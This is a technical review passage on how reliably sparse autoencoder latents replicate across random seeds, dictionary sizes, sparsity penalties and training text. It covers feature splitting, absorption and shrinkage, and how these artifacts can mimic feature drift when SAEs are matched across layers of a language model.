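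Most studies count a pair of latents as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. EleutherAI chose this value by looking at one pair of SAEs. Pairing latents by encoder direction sometimes gives different matches than pairing them by decoder direction, and a threshold of 0.7 excluded more than 99% of the latents whose matches differed.

Neither method works well when one SAE has a single latent where the other has several narrower ones. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use optimal transport instead. They weight each latent by the mean square of its activation, then look for the transport plan that moves one dictionary's weights onto the other's with the smallest total penalty, where moving weight between dissimilar latents is penalized more. The plan can split a latent's weight among several partners. If four narrow latents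 each cover a quarter of a broad latent's weight, each one's activations have a cosine of only 0.5 with the broad latent's. One-to-one comparison would pair the broad latent with one of them and leave the other three with unrelated partners, while a transport plan would send a quarter of the broad latent's weight to each.

### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on an MLP of Pythia-160M. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, 42% of latents were shared. EleutherAI's blog post gave 53% for what seems to be the same setup, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B comes from an SAE with four times as many latents, also trained on an MLP, not the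 residual stream. Agreement fell as they added latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

The matched cosines on Pythia-160M fell into a high group, where the paired latents were close counterparts, and a low group, where they were nearly unrelated. An average over the whole dictionary, such as the mean matched cosine that Song and colleagues propose as a measure of consistency, hides this split. An average of 0.75 could mean that every latent has a matched cosine of 0.75, or that two thirds have 0.98 and the rest have 0.3. A researcher who follows a single feature between layers therefore needs to know how well that particular feature replicates.

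A latent with a convincing interpretation may not reappear when the SAE is retrained with a different seed. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An automatically generated explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where the latent was active, yet the latent's similarity to its match in the other SAE was only 0.10. Training more SAEs slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart, but with nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

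### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Gerasimov and colleagues turned the comparison into a measurement for each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. They took one SAE as the reference and estimated the reappearance probability of its latent i as

p̂ᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ 1[maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7]

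Here eᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the direction of latent j in the k-th of the other SAEs, and 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With N = 95, a latent with a match in 76 of the other SAEs gets a value of 0.8. If the seeds are independent, the standard error of the estimate is at most about 0.05.

On average, about a quarter of the latents in one of these SAEs have no match in another, although both were trained on the same layer. If 75% of latents matched between SAEs from two different layers, that would be no more change than retraining produces.

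This figure is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but Gerasimov and colleagues' criterion ignores encoder directions, and their SAE was smaller. They call a latent stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. When they increased the training data to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

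The type of SAE made a large difference at this layer:

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81% | 0.3% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60% | 4% |

JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and set activations below it to zero. Gerasimov and colleagues see a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, but that can't fully explain the results. The L1 SAE with 91 active latents was considerably more stable than the TopK SAE with 32 and explained nearly as much variance, though it needed almost three times as many active latents to do so.

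The unstable share also varies by layer. In a separate survey of GPT-2, it fell from 22% at layer 4 to 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10, so a replication level measured at one layer can't be assumed to hold at another. This trend could easily mislead a study of drift, since features may seem to settle into fixed directions in later layers only because SAEs replicate better there.

Unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate, the researchers deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, which more than offset the difference. Deleting the unstable latents still reduced explained variance only slightly, whereas deleting the stable ones reduced it substantially. The results were similar when they fed these reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted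 the next token.

The unstable latents also tended to respond to the spelling of words. Automatic explanations contained the word "substring" for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, and the word "phrase" for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones. Stability seems to depend on something the model has learned, because the share of stable latents fell sharply when the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic explanations of that model's latents could still score highly.

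### Unstable latents and the subspaces they span

An unstable latent might be noise, or it might be one of many possible ways to describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They used effective rank to estimate how many dimensions the decoder directions of a group of latents fill, giving less weight to dimensions the group barely uses. Groups of unstable latents filled about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large groups of stable latents.

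They then tested whether different seeds place their unstable latents in the same subspace. Let X_s be the matrix of unstable decoder directions in SAE s, and let P_a(r) be the projection onto the r most important dimensions of the unstable directions in SAE a. The share that the subspace from one SAE captures in the other is

‖P_a(r) X_s‖² / ‖X_s‖²

This share was close to what SAE s achieved with its own best r dimensions. A classifier trained to recognize unstable latents by their directions in one SAE worked about as well in another.

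These subspaces are large enough to overlap substantially by chance. A random subspace of r dimensions captures r/768 of any set of directions on average, so 450 random dimensions would capture 59%. Agreement between seeds is therefore weaker evidence here than it would be if r were small.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a shared subspace could cause instability. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had generic directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly with every seed, while latents for the other 20 reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The SAEs still matched on the subspace of those 20 features better than chance.

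A few latents can cover a plane in many ways. Three directions 120° apart can produce any vector in the plane without negative activations, and they still can after any rotation within the plane. Training with different seeds can therefore give different directions for the same plane.

Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the low reappearance probability in the simulation, however. With four evenly spaced latents in the plane, every direction in it is within 45° of some latent, and a match at 0.7 allows slightly more than 45°. If every SAE had four such latents, every latent in the plane would have found a match. The low probability suggests that the SAEs had very few latents in the plane or mixed its directions with others. Gerasimov and colleagues present the simulation as one mechanism that can produce instability, not as proof that it explains every unstable latent in GPT-2.

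### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of SAEs for every layer takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of stability within a single dictionary. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70m, using three seeds and three values of k, the number of active latents. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in both other SAEs.

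After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3.4% at k = 256. Stability rose steeply with training for the two smaller values of k and stayed near zero for the largest. At k = 256, 69% of latents never fired, but even among those that fired often enough to measure, only about 16% were stable. Sparsity may be too weak at k = 256 to determine the dictionary, since the activations have only 512 dimensions.

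These percentages depend on the number of seeds. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.9 has an 81% chance of matching in two other SAEs, but a 66% chance of matching in four. Lim and colleagues' criterion for "stable" is therefore weaker than Gerasimov and colleagues' requirement of 95% across 95 SAEs.

The best single predictor of stability was neighbour crowding, the mean cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents were more likely to reappear, although the researchers had expected isolated directions to reappear with every seed. For a randomly chosen pair of one stable and one unstable latent, crowding ranked the two correctly 82% of the time (an AUROC of 0.816), compared with 61% for firing frequency. A classifier that combined both with four other statistics reached 87%.

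A crowded latent might match more often only because it has more directions nearby to match by accident. Lim and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they randomly rotated one dictionary, which preserves crowding but destroys any true correspondence. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7, and crowding no longer predicted which latents had the best matches. Second, they compared activations. Stable latents and their matches fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. This is good evidence that a stable latent's match is the same latent and not another direction from a shared subspace.

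The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models as one trained on them directly. On GPT-2 it scored worse than chance (0.414), but rescaling its inputs to GPT-2's statistics raised the score to 0.772. It can help pick out latents worth following between layers, but it only predicts whether their cosine will exceed 0.7. A researcher still needs a second SAE to measure the replication level.

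### Making dictionaries agree

The simplest remedy is to use an L1 penalty or fewer active latents, though this makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried giving low-variance directions more weight in the reconstruction error, which made latents more stable but greatly reduced explained variance. This weighting is also close to whitening, so it creates similar problems for comparisons between layers.

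Their more successful method combined several SAEs. They collected the latents from all the runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probability and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. It scored slightly better on two standard benchmarks and slightly worse on two others. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs for every layer, although a modest number was enough. Some latents also shifted back towards less reproducible directions during the final training, apparently because those directions help with reconstruction.

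In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on the SAE's squared weights. On Pythia-70M, across three seeds, the proportion of live latents that met the strict criterion for being shared rose from under 2% to about 35%.

But the penalty killed about 90% of the latents. In one SAE, 1,699 out of 16,384 survived. Taking 35% of these gives about 600 shared latents, compared with at most about 330 before. So the number of reproducible latents may have roughly doubled, a much smaller increase than the change in percentages. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not train a small SAE without the penalty to check.

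The penalty also seemed to make latents more useful for steering. When the researchers steered the model with single latents, its text changed in the expected way in 13.0% of trials, up from 6.3%. But they could only test latents with a valid explanation, and 115 of the 300 they sampled from the penalized SAE had none. Counting those as failures would lower the success rate to 8.0%.

Jedryszek and Crook's baseline of under 2% is hard to reconcile with Lim and colleagues' 64% for the same layer of the same model. Jedryszek and Crook used a stricter criterion and twice as many latents, but fewer than 10% of their latents had even a decoder match above 0.7. Training length could explain part of the gap, since Lim and colleagues found much lower stability early in training. A replication level from someone else's SAEs is therefore a poor substitute for measuring one's own.

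Another approach is to train several SAEs together and reward them for learning similar latents. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposed this and used data with known features to test how well agreement between SAEs indicates that they found the true ones. The correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.625 for ordinary SAEs and 0.668 for SAEs trained to agree, so agreement is an imperfect guide in both cases. SAEs trained to agree also can't be used to measure a replication level, because they aren't independent estimates.

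### What a seed comparison allows a drift study to claim

An unstable latent's direction at layer 7 is one of many that the SAE could have learned, so failing to find it at layer 8 is not evidence about the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents with a match in the next layer were mostly stable. A survey that includes unstable latents will therefore count many of them as features that vanished.

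The subspace that the unstable latents span may still be comparable across layers. A researcher could apply the formula for shared subspaces to two layers and compare the result with the value for two seeds at one layer and with the r/768 expected by chance. If the layer 7 subspace matched the one at layer 8 much less well than it matched the one from a retrained layer 7 SAE, that would suggest that this region of the residual stream had changed, but it wouldn't show which feature had moved.

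Even a stable latent needs its cosines reported. A latent that comes back with a cosine of 0.72 in all 95 SAEs has a reappearance probability of 1, yet each new estimate is 44° from the original, so the latent would be useless for detecting a drift of 30°. On Pythia-70m, the mean best-match cosine in Lim and colleagues' SAEs was about 0.79, or 38°.

A match of 0.7 is also too low to show that two latents have the same effect on a model's output. Li removed a latent's contribution from the activations of an image model, then did the same with its match from another seed, and compared the effects on the output. Li counted the effects as equivalent if the squared difference between them was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first latent's effect. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs met this criterion, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

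Most of these outcomes are predictable from the layer where the removal takes place. There, the relative squared difference between the two contributions is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the activations of the two latents across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Whatever the value of r, the result can't be lower than 1 − c²ρ². To get it down to a quarter, cρ must be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore fails at this layer even if both latents fire on exactly the same tokens in the same proportions. At the other extreme, Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two SAEs can both reconstruct the data perfectly and contain latents that have the same direction but never fire together.

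The between-layer and same-layer comparisons in a drift study should also differ only in whether the layer changes. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. SAEs may match well just because they share starting weights. If a researcher compares these SAEs between layers, but uses fresh seeds to measure how well SAEs trained on the same layer match, SAEs from different layers could look more alike than two from the same layer.

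### Errors that every seed repeats

Retraining reveals only errors that vary with the seed. When d and u always occur together, every seed may learn the same combined latent, so a replication level near 1 wouldn't show that d had rotated.

L1 SAEs show that dictionaries can be consistent without being accurate. On language models, they agree across seeds more than TopK SAEs do, but in Song and colleagues' synthetic test they recovered the true directions much less well. Runs will agree if the penalty pulls them all towards the same compromise, even an inaccurate one.

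Using the same training data can also make SAEs from different seeds agree more. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained every SAE on the same tokens in the same order. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes features easier to match across seeds. If so, the replication levels are too high, and a study that uses them as a baseline for SAEs trained on different data at another layer would overstate drift.

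Another problem can occur within a single dictionary. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the latents active on a noun such as "shovel" with those active on the same word after an adjective, as in "yellow shovel". They expected the noun's latents to stay active, but typically 20% to 60% of them switched off. Some loss is unavoidable in a TopK SAE, where every newly active latent displaces another, but the same pattern appeared in other types of SAE. A latent could have the same direction in every retrained SAE and still miss the feature in some contexts. A study that identifies features by the inputs that activate them could then mistake a change in context for the loss of a feature. To find such errors, researchers would need to vary the inputs or the training settings that all the seeds share.

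## Changing the dictionary's size, sparsity penalty or training data

Dictionary size, sparsity penalty and training text can each distort a learned direction in the same way for every random seed. This distortion can look like drift between layers, either because the two SAEs have different settings or because the same setting has a different effect at each layer.

### When one latent becomes several

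Larger dictionaries often contain several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent, which is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text in a larger SAE. Feature splitting changes the directions in the dictionary while the model stays the same.

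The size of the change is easy to work out. Suppose a broad latent covers two equally common features with directions c₁ and c₂ of length 1 and a cosine of r between them. The latent points along their average, (c₁ + c₂)/2. The dot product of the average with c₁ is (1 + r)/2, and its length is √((1 + r)/2), so its cosine with either feature is

√((1 + r)/2)

For r = 0.5, the cosine is 0.87, an angle of 30°. If the SAE at layer 7 has the broad latent and the SAE at layer 8 has the two narrow ones, a researcher will measure 30° of drift where there is none. With n features instead of two, the cosine is √((1 + (n − 1)r)/n), which falls towards √r (0.71 here) as n grows.

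The problem is worse when the features differ in frequency. If c₁ is three times as common as c₂ and the two never occur together, the single latent with the lowest squared error has a cosine of 0.99 with c₁ and 0.64 with c₂. With a matching threshold of 0.7, c₁ would count as unchanged and c₂ as new.

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 8, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second smallest SAE, 657 had no counterpart in the smallest with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. To test whether these latents captured anything new, the researchers inserted latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one. Inserting latents without such a counterpart tended to improve the reconstruction, while inserting the others tended to worsen it because the SAE then represented the same content twice.

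A small SAE also misses some content altogether. The larger SAE had a latent for the phrase "make sure", but the closest latents in the smaller one had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. If the smaller SAE had been trained on layer 7 and the larger on layer 8, "make sure" would have looked like a feature that the model first computed at layer 8.

Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggests that these latents combined simpler ones. For example, an SAE might represent a blue square with separate "blue" and "square" latents, or with a single "blue square" latent if its dictionary has room. If the two parts are perpendicular and equally strong, the combined latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent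 for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so combinations of simpler latents don't fully account for a wide dictionary.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports more stability in SAEs trained on the outputs of two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the latents in a 4,096-latent SAE had matches at all five larger sizes tested, up to 131,072 latents.

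This is compatible with Leask and colleagues' result because Peng and colleagues counted how many latents of a small SAE survive in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues counted how many latents of a larger SAE were already in the small one. In an informal comparison on layer 8 of GPT-2, 89% of the latents in an SAE with 3,072 latents had a match in one with 12,288, but only 26% of the larger SAE's latents had a match in the smaller. If SAEs at two layers differ in size, features may therefore seem to persist or vanish depending on which layer has the larger dictionary.

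### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies pairs of features in which one, the child, occurs only when the other, the parent, does. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. An SAE can represent "short" with one latent instead of two if the latent for "short" also includes the direction for "starts with S". The "starts with S" latent then stays off for that word.

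Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length 1 for the parent and the child, each present at strength 1. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs in which δ, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of absorption:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | p − δc | p |
| Child | c | c + δp |

When only the parent feature is present, the parent latent has an activation of 1 and the reconstruction is p. When both features are present, the parent latent has an activation of 1 − δ and the child latent 1, so the reconstruction is

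(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the total activation falls from 2 to 2 − δ. The L1 penalty is therefore lowest at δ = 1, where the parent latent never fires on the child's inputs.

In this proof, the child's decoder direction gets longer as δ rises, and that alone would lower the activations. If all decoder directions must have length 1, the activations add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This total still falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1, so the argument holds.

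The cosine between c and c + δp is 1/√(1 + δ²). At full absorption this is 0.71, so the child latent has turned by 45° although the model hasn't changed. The parent latent's encoder direction has also turned by 45°, but its decoder direction is still correct.

SAEs trained on artificial data behaved as the proof predicts. With four perpendicular features that occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), the child's latent absorbed the parent's direction. Absorption was partial when the parent's strength varied slightly or when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. In partial absorption, the parent latent still fires but more weakly. If the child latent's decoder direction has length 1, the activations that Chanin and colleagues list imply that it turned by about 38° in the first case and about 18°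 in the second.

Absorption can also make a researcher attribute real drift to the wrong feature. Suppose the SAEs at both layers fully absorb the parent, and the parent's direction changes from p to p′, which is perpendicular to both p and c, while the child's direction stays at c. The child latents point along c + p and c + p′, which have a cosine of 0.5, so the child appears to have turned by 60° although only the parent moved.

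In a real model the effect on directions seems to be much smaller. Chanin and colleagues used the public Gemma Scope SAEs to test whether Gemma 2 2B could name the first letter of a word. At layer 3, one latent fired on most words that start with S, but on "short" a latent for that word fired instead. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter. The researchers also trained a linear classifier, or probe, to recognize words that start with S. Once they had removed the latent's component along the probe direction, setting the latent to zero had almost no effect.

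The "short" latent had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of the general latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the letter's direction. If the general latent's decoder has the correct direction for the letter, absorption tilted the "short" latent by about 12°. The tilt in the proof is 45° because parent and child are equally strong there. A specific latent could absorb several parents and tilt further, and Chanin and colleagues suspect that this one absorbed other concepts related to the word.

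The gaps in the general latent's activations are a bigger problem for anyone who identifies features by the inputs that activate them. If the layer 7 SAE has the gap for "short" and the layer 8 SAE doesn't, the feature will seem to have spread to a new word.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates it, because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely off and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. They saw no clear trend in absorption over the first 18 layers of Gemma 2, which is some reassurance when comparing those layers. Their method doesn't work in later layers, because attention has already copied the first letter to the position where the model answers.

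### Why hierarchies are unstable

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that an ideal dictionary trained with an L1 penalty can't keep separate latents for a parent feature and its child. Dorrell proves this by working out what must be true of a dictionary that no small change can improve.

For two latents, let θ be the angle between their decoder directions. Let s = a/μ − 1, where a is the second latent's activation and μ is its mean, so s is −1 whenever that latent is off. The condition is that −cos θ must lie between the lowest and highest values of s among inputs where the first latent is off.

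Suppose the second latent has an activation of 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.05, so s is 19 when it is on and −1 when it is off. If the latents are independent, s takes both values while the first latent is off. The allowed range for −cos θ is then −1 to 19, which includes every possible value, so the latents can have any angle between them. If the first latent is the parent of the second, the second is always off when the first is, so s can only be −1. This requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents have the same direction.

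Splitting avoids the problem by replacing the parent latent with narrower ones, while absorption keeps the parent latent but turns it off on the child's inputs.

Dorrell also argues that splitting continues as dictionaries grow. If an input activates two latents with different directions, a new latent pointing at that input can reconstruct it with less total activation, as the single latent along d + 0.75u did. With enough latents, giving every input its own latent is an optimal solution. Under this theory, there is no reason to expect directions to settle once the dictionary is large enough.

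Peng and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their theory assumes a limit on the number of active latents and no penalty on activations. If the limit is right for the data, a growing dictionary recovers the most common features first, and a large enough one recovers both parent and child features. They tested this on hierarchies of prefixes, places and species. Recovery at every level was best in one of the two largest SAEs, though recovery of some parents fell at intermediate sizes before rising again.

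The two theories conflict mainly because they apply to different training objectives. An L1 penalty raises the loss whenever the parent latent is active, whereas a fixed limit on active latents adds no penalty for an extra one if there is room for it. Chanin and colleagues did find absorption under a fixed limit, but their artificial test allowed an average of two active latents per input, slightly fewer than the data's average of about 2.14 active features. A higher limit might have prevented the absorption. Peng and colleagues' results come from embedding models, and parent latents may not return in the same way in SAEs trained on a residual stream.

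The scale of the activations can also determine whether a dictionary has a broad latent or several narrow ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study a parent direction v of length 1 and children v + αrᵢ, where each rᵢ is a different perpendicular direction. The SAE pays λ for each active latent, however strongly it fires. When k children are present, k separate latents reconstruct them perfectly at a cost of kλ. A single latent along v costs λ and leaves a squared error of α²k. The single latent is cheaper when

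λ > α²k/(k − 1)

(Zhang and colleagues call this outcome absorption too, although here the children lose their latents.)

With two active children and α² = 0.5, the threshold is 1. If the residual stream is twice as large at a later layer, squared errors quadruple and the threshold rises to 4. At λ = 2, the earlier SAE will have one latent for the whole family, while the later SAE will have a separate latent for each child. Each child latent has a cosine of 0.82 with the family latent, which would look like a 35° rotation, although the model only scaled up its activations.

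Trained TopK SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 synthetic settings. In Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues compared the predicted order of word families with how much closer the SAE's decoder directions were to the parent than to the children. On families they hadn't used to develop the measure, the correlation had the expected sign, at −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. But they used a different estimate of the family's direction at each layer, so the two figures don't show that the effect grows with depth.

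According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), other toy-model studies generally agree that standard SAEs recover features in favourable conditions but fail through splitting and absorption when features form hierarchies. Some newer designs, such as *Tree SAE* (2026), build the hierarchy into the dictionary.

### Activations that are too small

An L1 penalty also distorts strengths through shrinkage, which lowers every active latent's activation by λ/2. If a feature's strength x is below λ/2, subtracting λ/2 would make it negative, so the best allowed activation is zero and the latent doesn't fire.

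Shrinkage doesn't change the cosine between two latents, because cosine ignores length. It does distort comparisons that depend on length, most of all where activations are small.

Suppose λ is 0.5, and a feature has strength 1 at an early layer and 4 at a later one. The SAEs' activations for it are 0.75 and 3.75, so the feature appears to grow fivefold instead of fourfold. The early SAE loses 25% of the feature's strength and the later one only 6%.

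Shrinkage also affects how often the latent fires. If the feature's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at the early layer, the cut-off at λ/2 = 0.25 keeps the latent at zero on a quarter of the inputs where the feature is present. If the strength is spread evenly between 0 and 4 at the later layer, the same cut-off keeps it at zero on 6% of them. The latent therefore seems to respond to many new inputs at the later layer, although the feature is present on the same inputs at both layers.

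Matching by squared distance can even select the wrong latent. Take a feature with direction d and strength 1, and let λ be 1. The correct latent contributes 0.5d, which has a squared distance of 0.25 from d. A different latent that contributes a vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 to d has a squared distance of 0.2. Squared distance favours the second latent, which is 26° off, over the one with exactly the right direction. (Threshold folding, a rescaling of latents before matching, addresses some differences in scale between SAEs.)

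Some SAEs fix decoder lengths at 1, while others let them vary and penalise each activation multiplied by its decoder's length. Dorrell shows that both versions have the same optimal solutions apart from rescaling. Researchers comparing latents' strengths should therefore compare each latent's whole contribution, which is its activation times its decoder vector. In a crosscoder, the penalty can shrink a latent's decoder at one layer to zero, which makes the feature look absent there.

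Several newer designs avoid shrinkage. Gated SAEs compute whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it fires, so penalizing the first need not reduce the second. JumpReLU SAEs add a fixed penalty λ to the loss for each active latent. The best activation is then exactly the feature's strength x, but firing reduces the loss only if x² is greater than λ, so a layer with small activations still loses more of them. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but they lose the weakest features of any input that has more than k. BatchTopK SAEs keep a fixed number of activations across a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.

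These designs don't solve the other problems. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, though most of the affected SAEs were JumpReLU.

### Different training text

Training text can change a dictionary more than the seed does. The informal comparison on layer 8 of GPT-2 varied one setting at a time, starting from TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents:

| What differed between the two SAEs | Latents with a match |
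|---|---|
| Seed | 55% |
| Type (TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU) | 54–60% |
| Number of active latents (16, 32 or 64) | 43–56% |
| Training text | 6–29% |

The lowest figure came from comparing TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with RedPajama, a broad collection of web pages, books and code. Even RedPajama and the Pile, which are both broad, gave only 29%. The exact figures may not carry over to better-trained SAEs, since about 30% of latents in these runs had no match between 100 million and 400 million training tokens.

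SAEs can learn some of the same features even when few of their latents match. In the same experiments, SAEs trained on one collection still reconstructed activations from the others reasonably well. Peng and colleagues found that 26–59% of latents matched between SAEs trained on five different kinds of text. For principal components, the directions of greatest variance, the figure was mostly 0% and at most 15%. Their theory predicts that two SAEs will share the features that occur often in both collections. A feature that is rare in one collection may get no latent in the SAE trained on it, even though the model can represent that feature.

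When a researcher compares public SAEs from different projects, a feature may seem to vanish between layers only because the second SAE was trained on too few examples of it. Training both SAEs on activations from the same tokens removes the difference in training data. Repeating the comparison with a second collection of text then shows whether the result depends on the text used.

Using one layer's SAE at another layer causes a related problem. Dorrell tested an SAE from layer 8 of GPT-2 and found no violations of the optimality condition among about 14 million pairs of latents. The number of violations rose as he applied the SAE to more distant layers. It also rose on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, where many of the violating pairs had become parent and child. For example, a latent for French loan words in English was active so often on French text that it was on whenever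 a certain grammatical latent was. Because a change of text alone can produce violations, they show that a dictionary no longer suits its data but not that any feature has changed direction.

### Repeating the measurement

The remedy is to repeat the comparison between layers at several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, each time giving both layers the same dictionary size and average number of active latents. The same L1 weight, λ, can produce very different sparsity across layers. Chanin and colleagues used one weight on the first eight layers of Llama 3.2 1B, and the average number of active latents ranged from 27 to 110. Dictionary size also affects sparsity. With a fixed penalty, the average number of active latents in Leask and colleagues' SAEs rose from 35 in the smallest to 44 in one with eight times as many latents. With TopK SAEs, researchers can match sparsity by choosing the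 same k.

The same number of active latents may still suit one layer better than another. In Gemma 2, the first-letter latents were most accurate with about 25–50 active in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. A single setting could make a feature look well defined at one layer and fragmented at another, so the comparison needs several settings.

A reasonable design is to train SAEs with 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents, using 32, 64 and 128 active latents at each size. That gives nine SAEs per layer, and nine cosines between the two layers for each feature. The researcher should also compare the nine SAEs within each layer, as with different seeds. If the cosine between layers is about 0.6 at all nine settings, and the cosines within each layer never fall below 0.9, the settings probably don't explain the difference between layers.

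If the cosine drops only in the largest dictionaries, that suggests splitting. The researcher can then check whether the earlier direction lies in the plane spanned by two later latents, because the average of two split directions lies in their plane even when its cosine with each is only 0.87.

Comparing SAEs across the grid won't reveal a distortion that occurs at every setting. Dorrell's condition rules out separate latents for a parent feature and its child at any L1 weight, so absorption could change the direction of the child's latent in all nine SAEs. For a feature with an obvious parent, estimating the direction without an SAE is a better check than training another SAE.

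## Matching separately trained dictionaries across layers

Much of the published evidence on how features change with depth comes from SAEs trained separately on each layer of a model. Researchers pair latents across layers by comparing decoder directions or by checking which latents fire on the same tokens. They then treat any remaining difference between paired latents as a change in the model, and a latent without a good match as a feature that the model dropped or newly computed.

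Two 2024 studies with this design give very different impressions of how long features last. Matched latents kept similar meanings for about five layers in one study, while more than half of the latents disappeared at every layer in the other.

### Pairing latents by their weights

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced SAE Match and tested it mainly on the Gemma Scope SAEs for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. The method needs only the SAEs' weights, not any text. Let aᵢ be the decoder vector of latent i at one layer and bⱼ that of latent j at the next. SAE Match looks for the one-to-one pairing π with the smallest total squared distance

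Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − b_π(i)‖²

Each term equals ‖aᵢ‖² + ‖b_π(i)‖² − 2aᵢ·b_π(i). Every latent appears once in any pairing, so the squared lengths add up to the same total, and the best pairing has the largest sum of dot products. For decoder vectors of length 1, this is the same as the Hungarian matching of cosines used to compare seeds. Balagansky and colleagues also included the encoder weights and biases in the distance, but the decoder alone worked about as well. The encoder alone did much worse, which makes sense if encoder directions also depend on which other features are nearby.

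The Gemma Scope SAEs are JumpReLU SAEs, so each latent has a threshold θᵢ. The thresholds grow with depth, as the activations do. Threshold folding moves them into the weights:

eᵢ′ = eᵢ/θᵢ, βᵢ′ = βᵢ/θᵢ, aᵢ′ = θᵢaᵢ, θᵢ′ = 1

where eᵢ is the latent's encoder direction and βᵢ its bias. A latent with a threshold of 4 and an activation of 6 now has a threshold of 1 and an activation of 1.5. Its decoder vector is four times as long, so it contributes the same vector as before.

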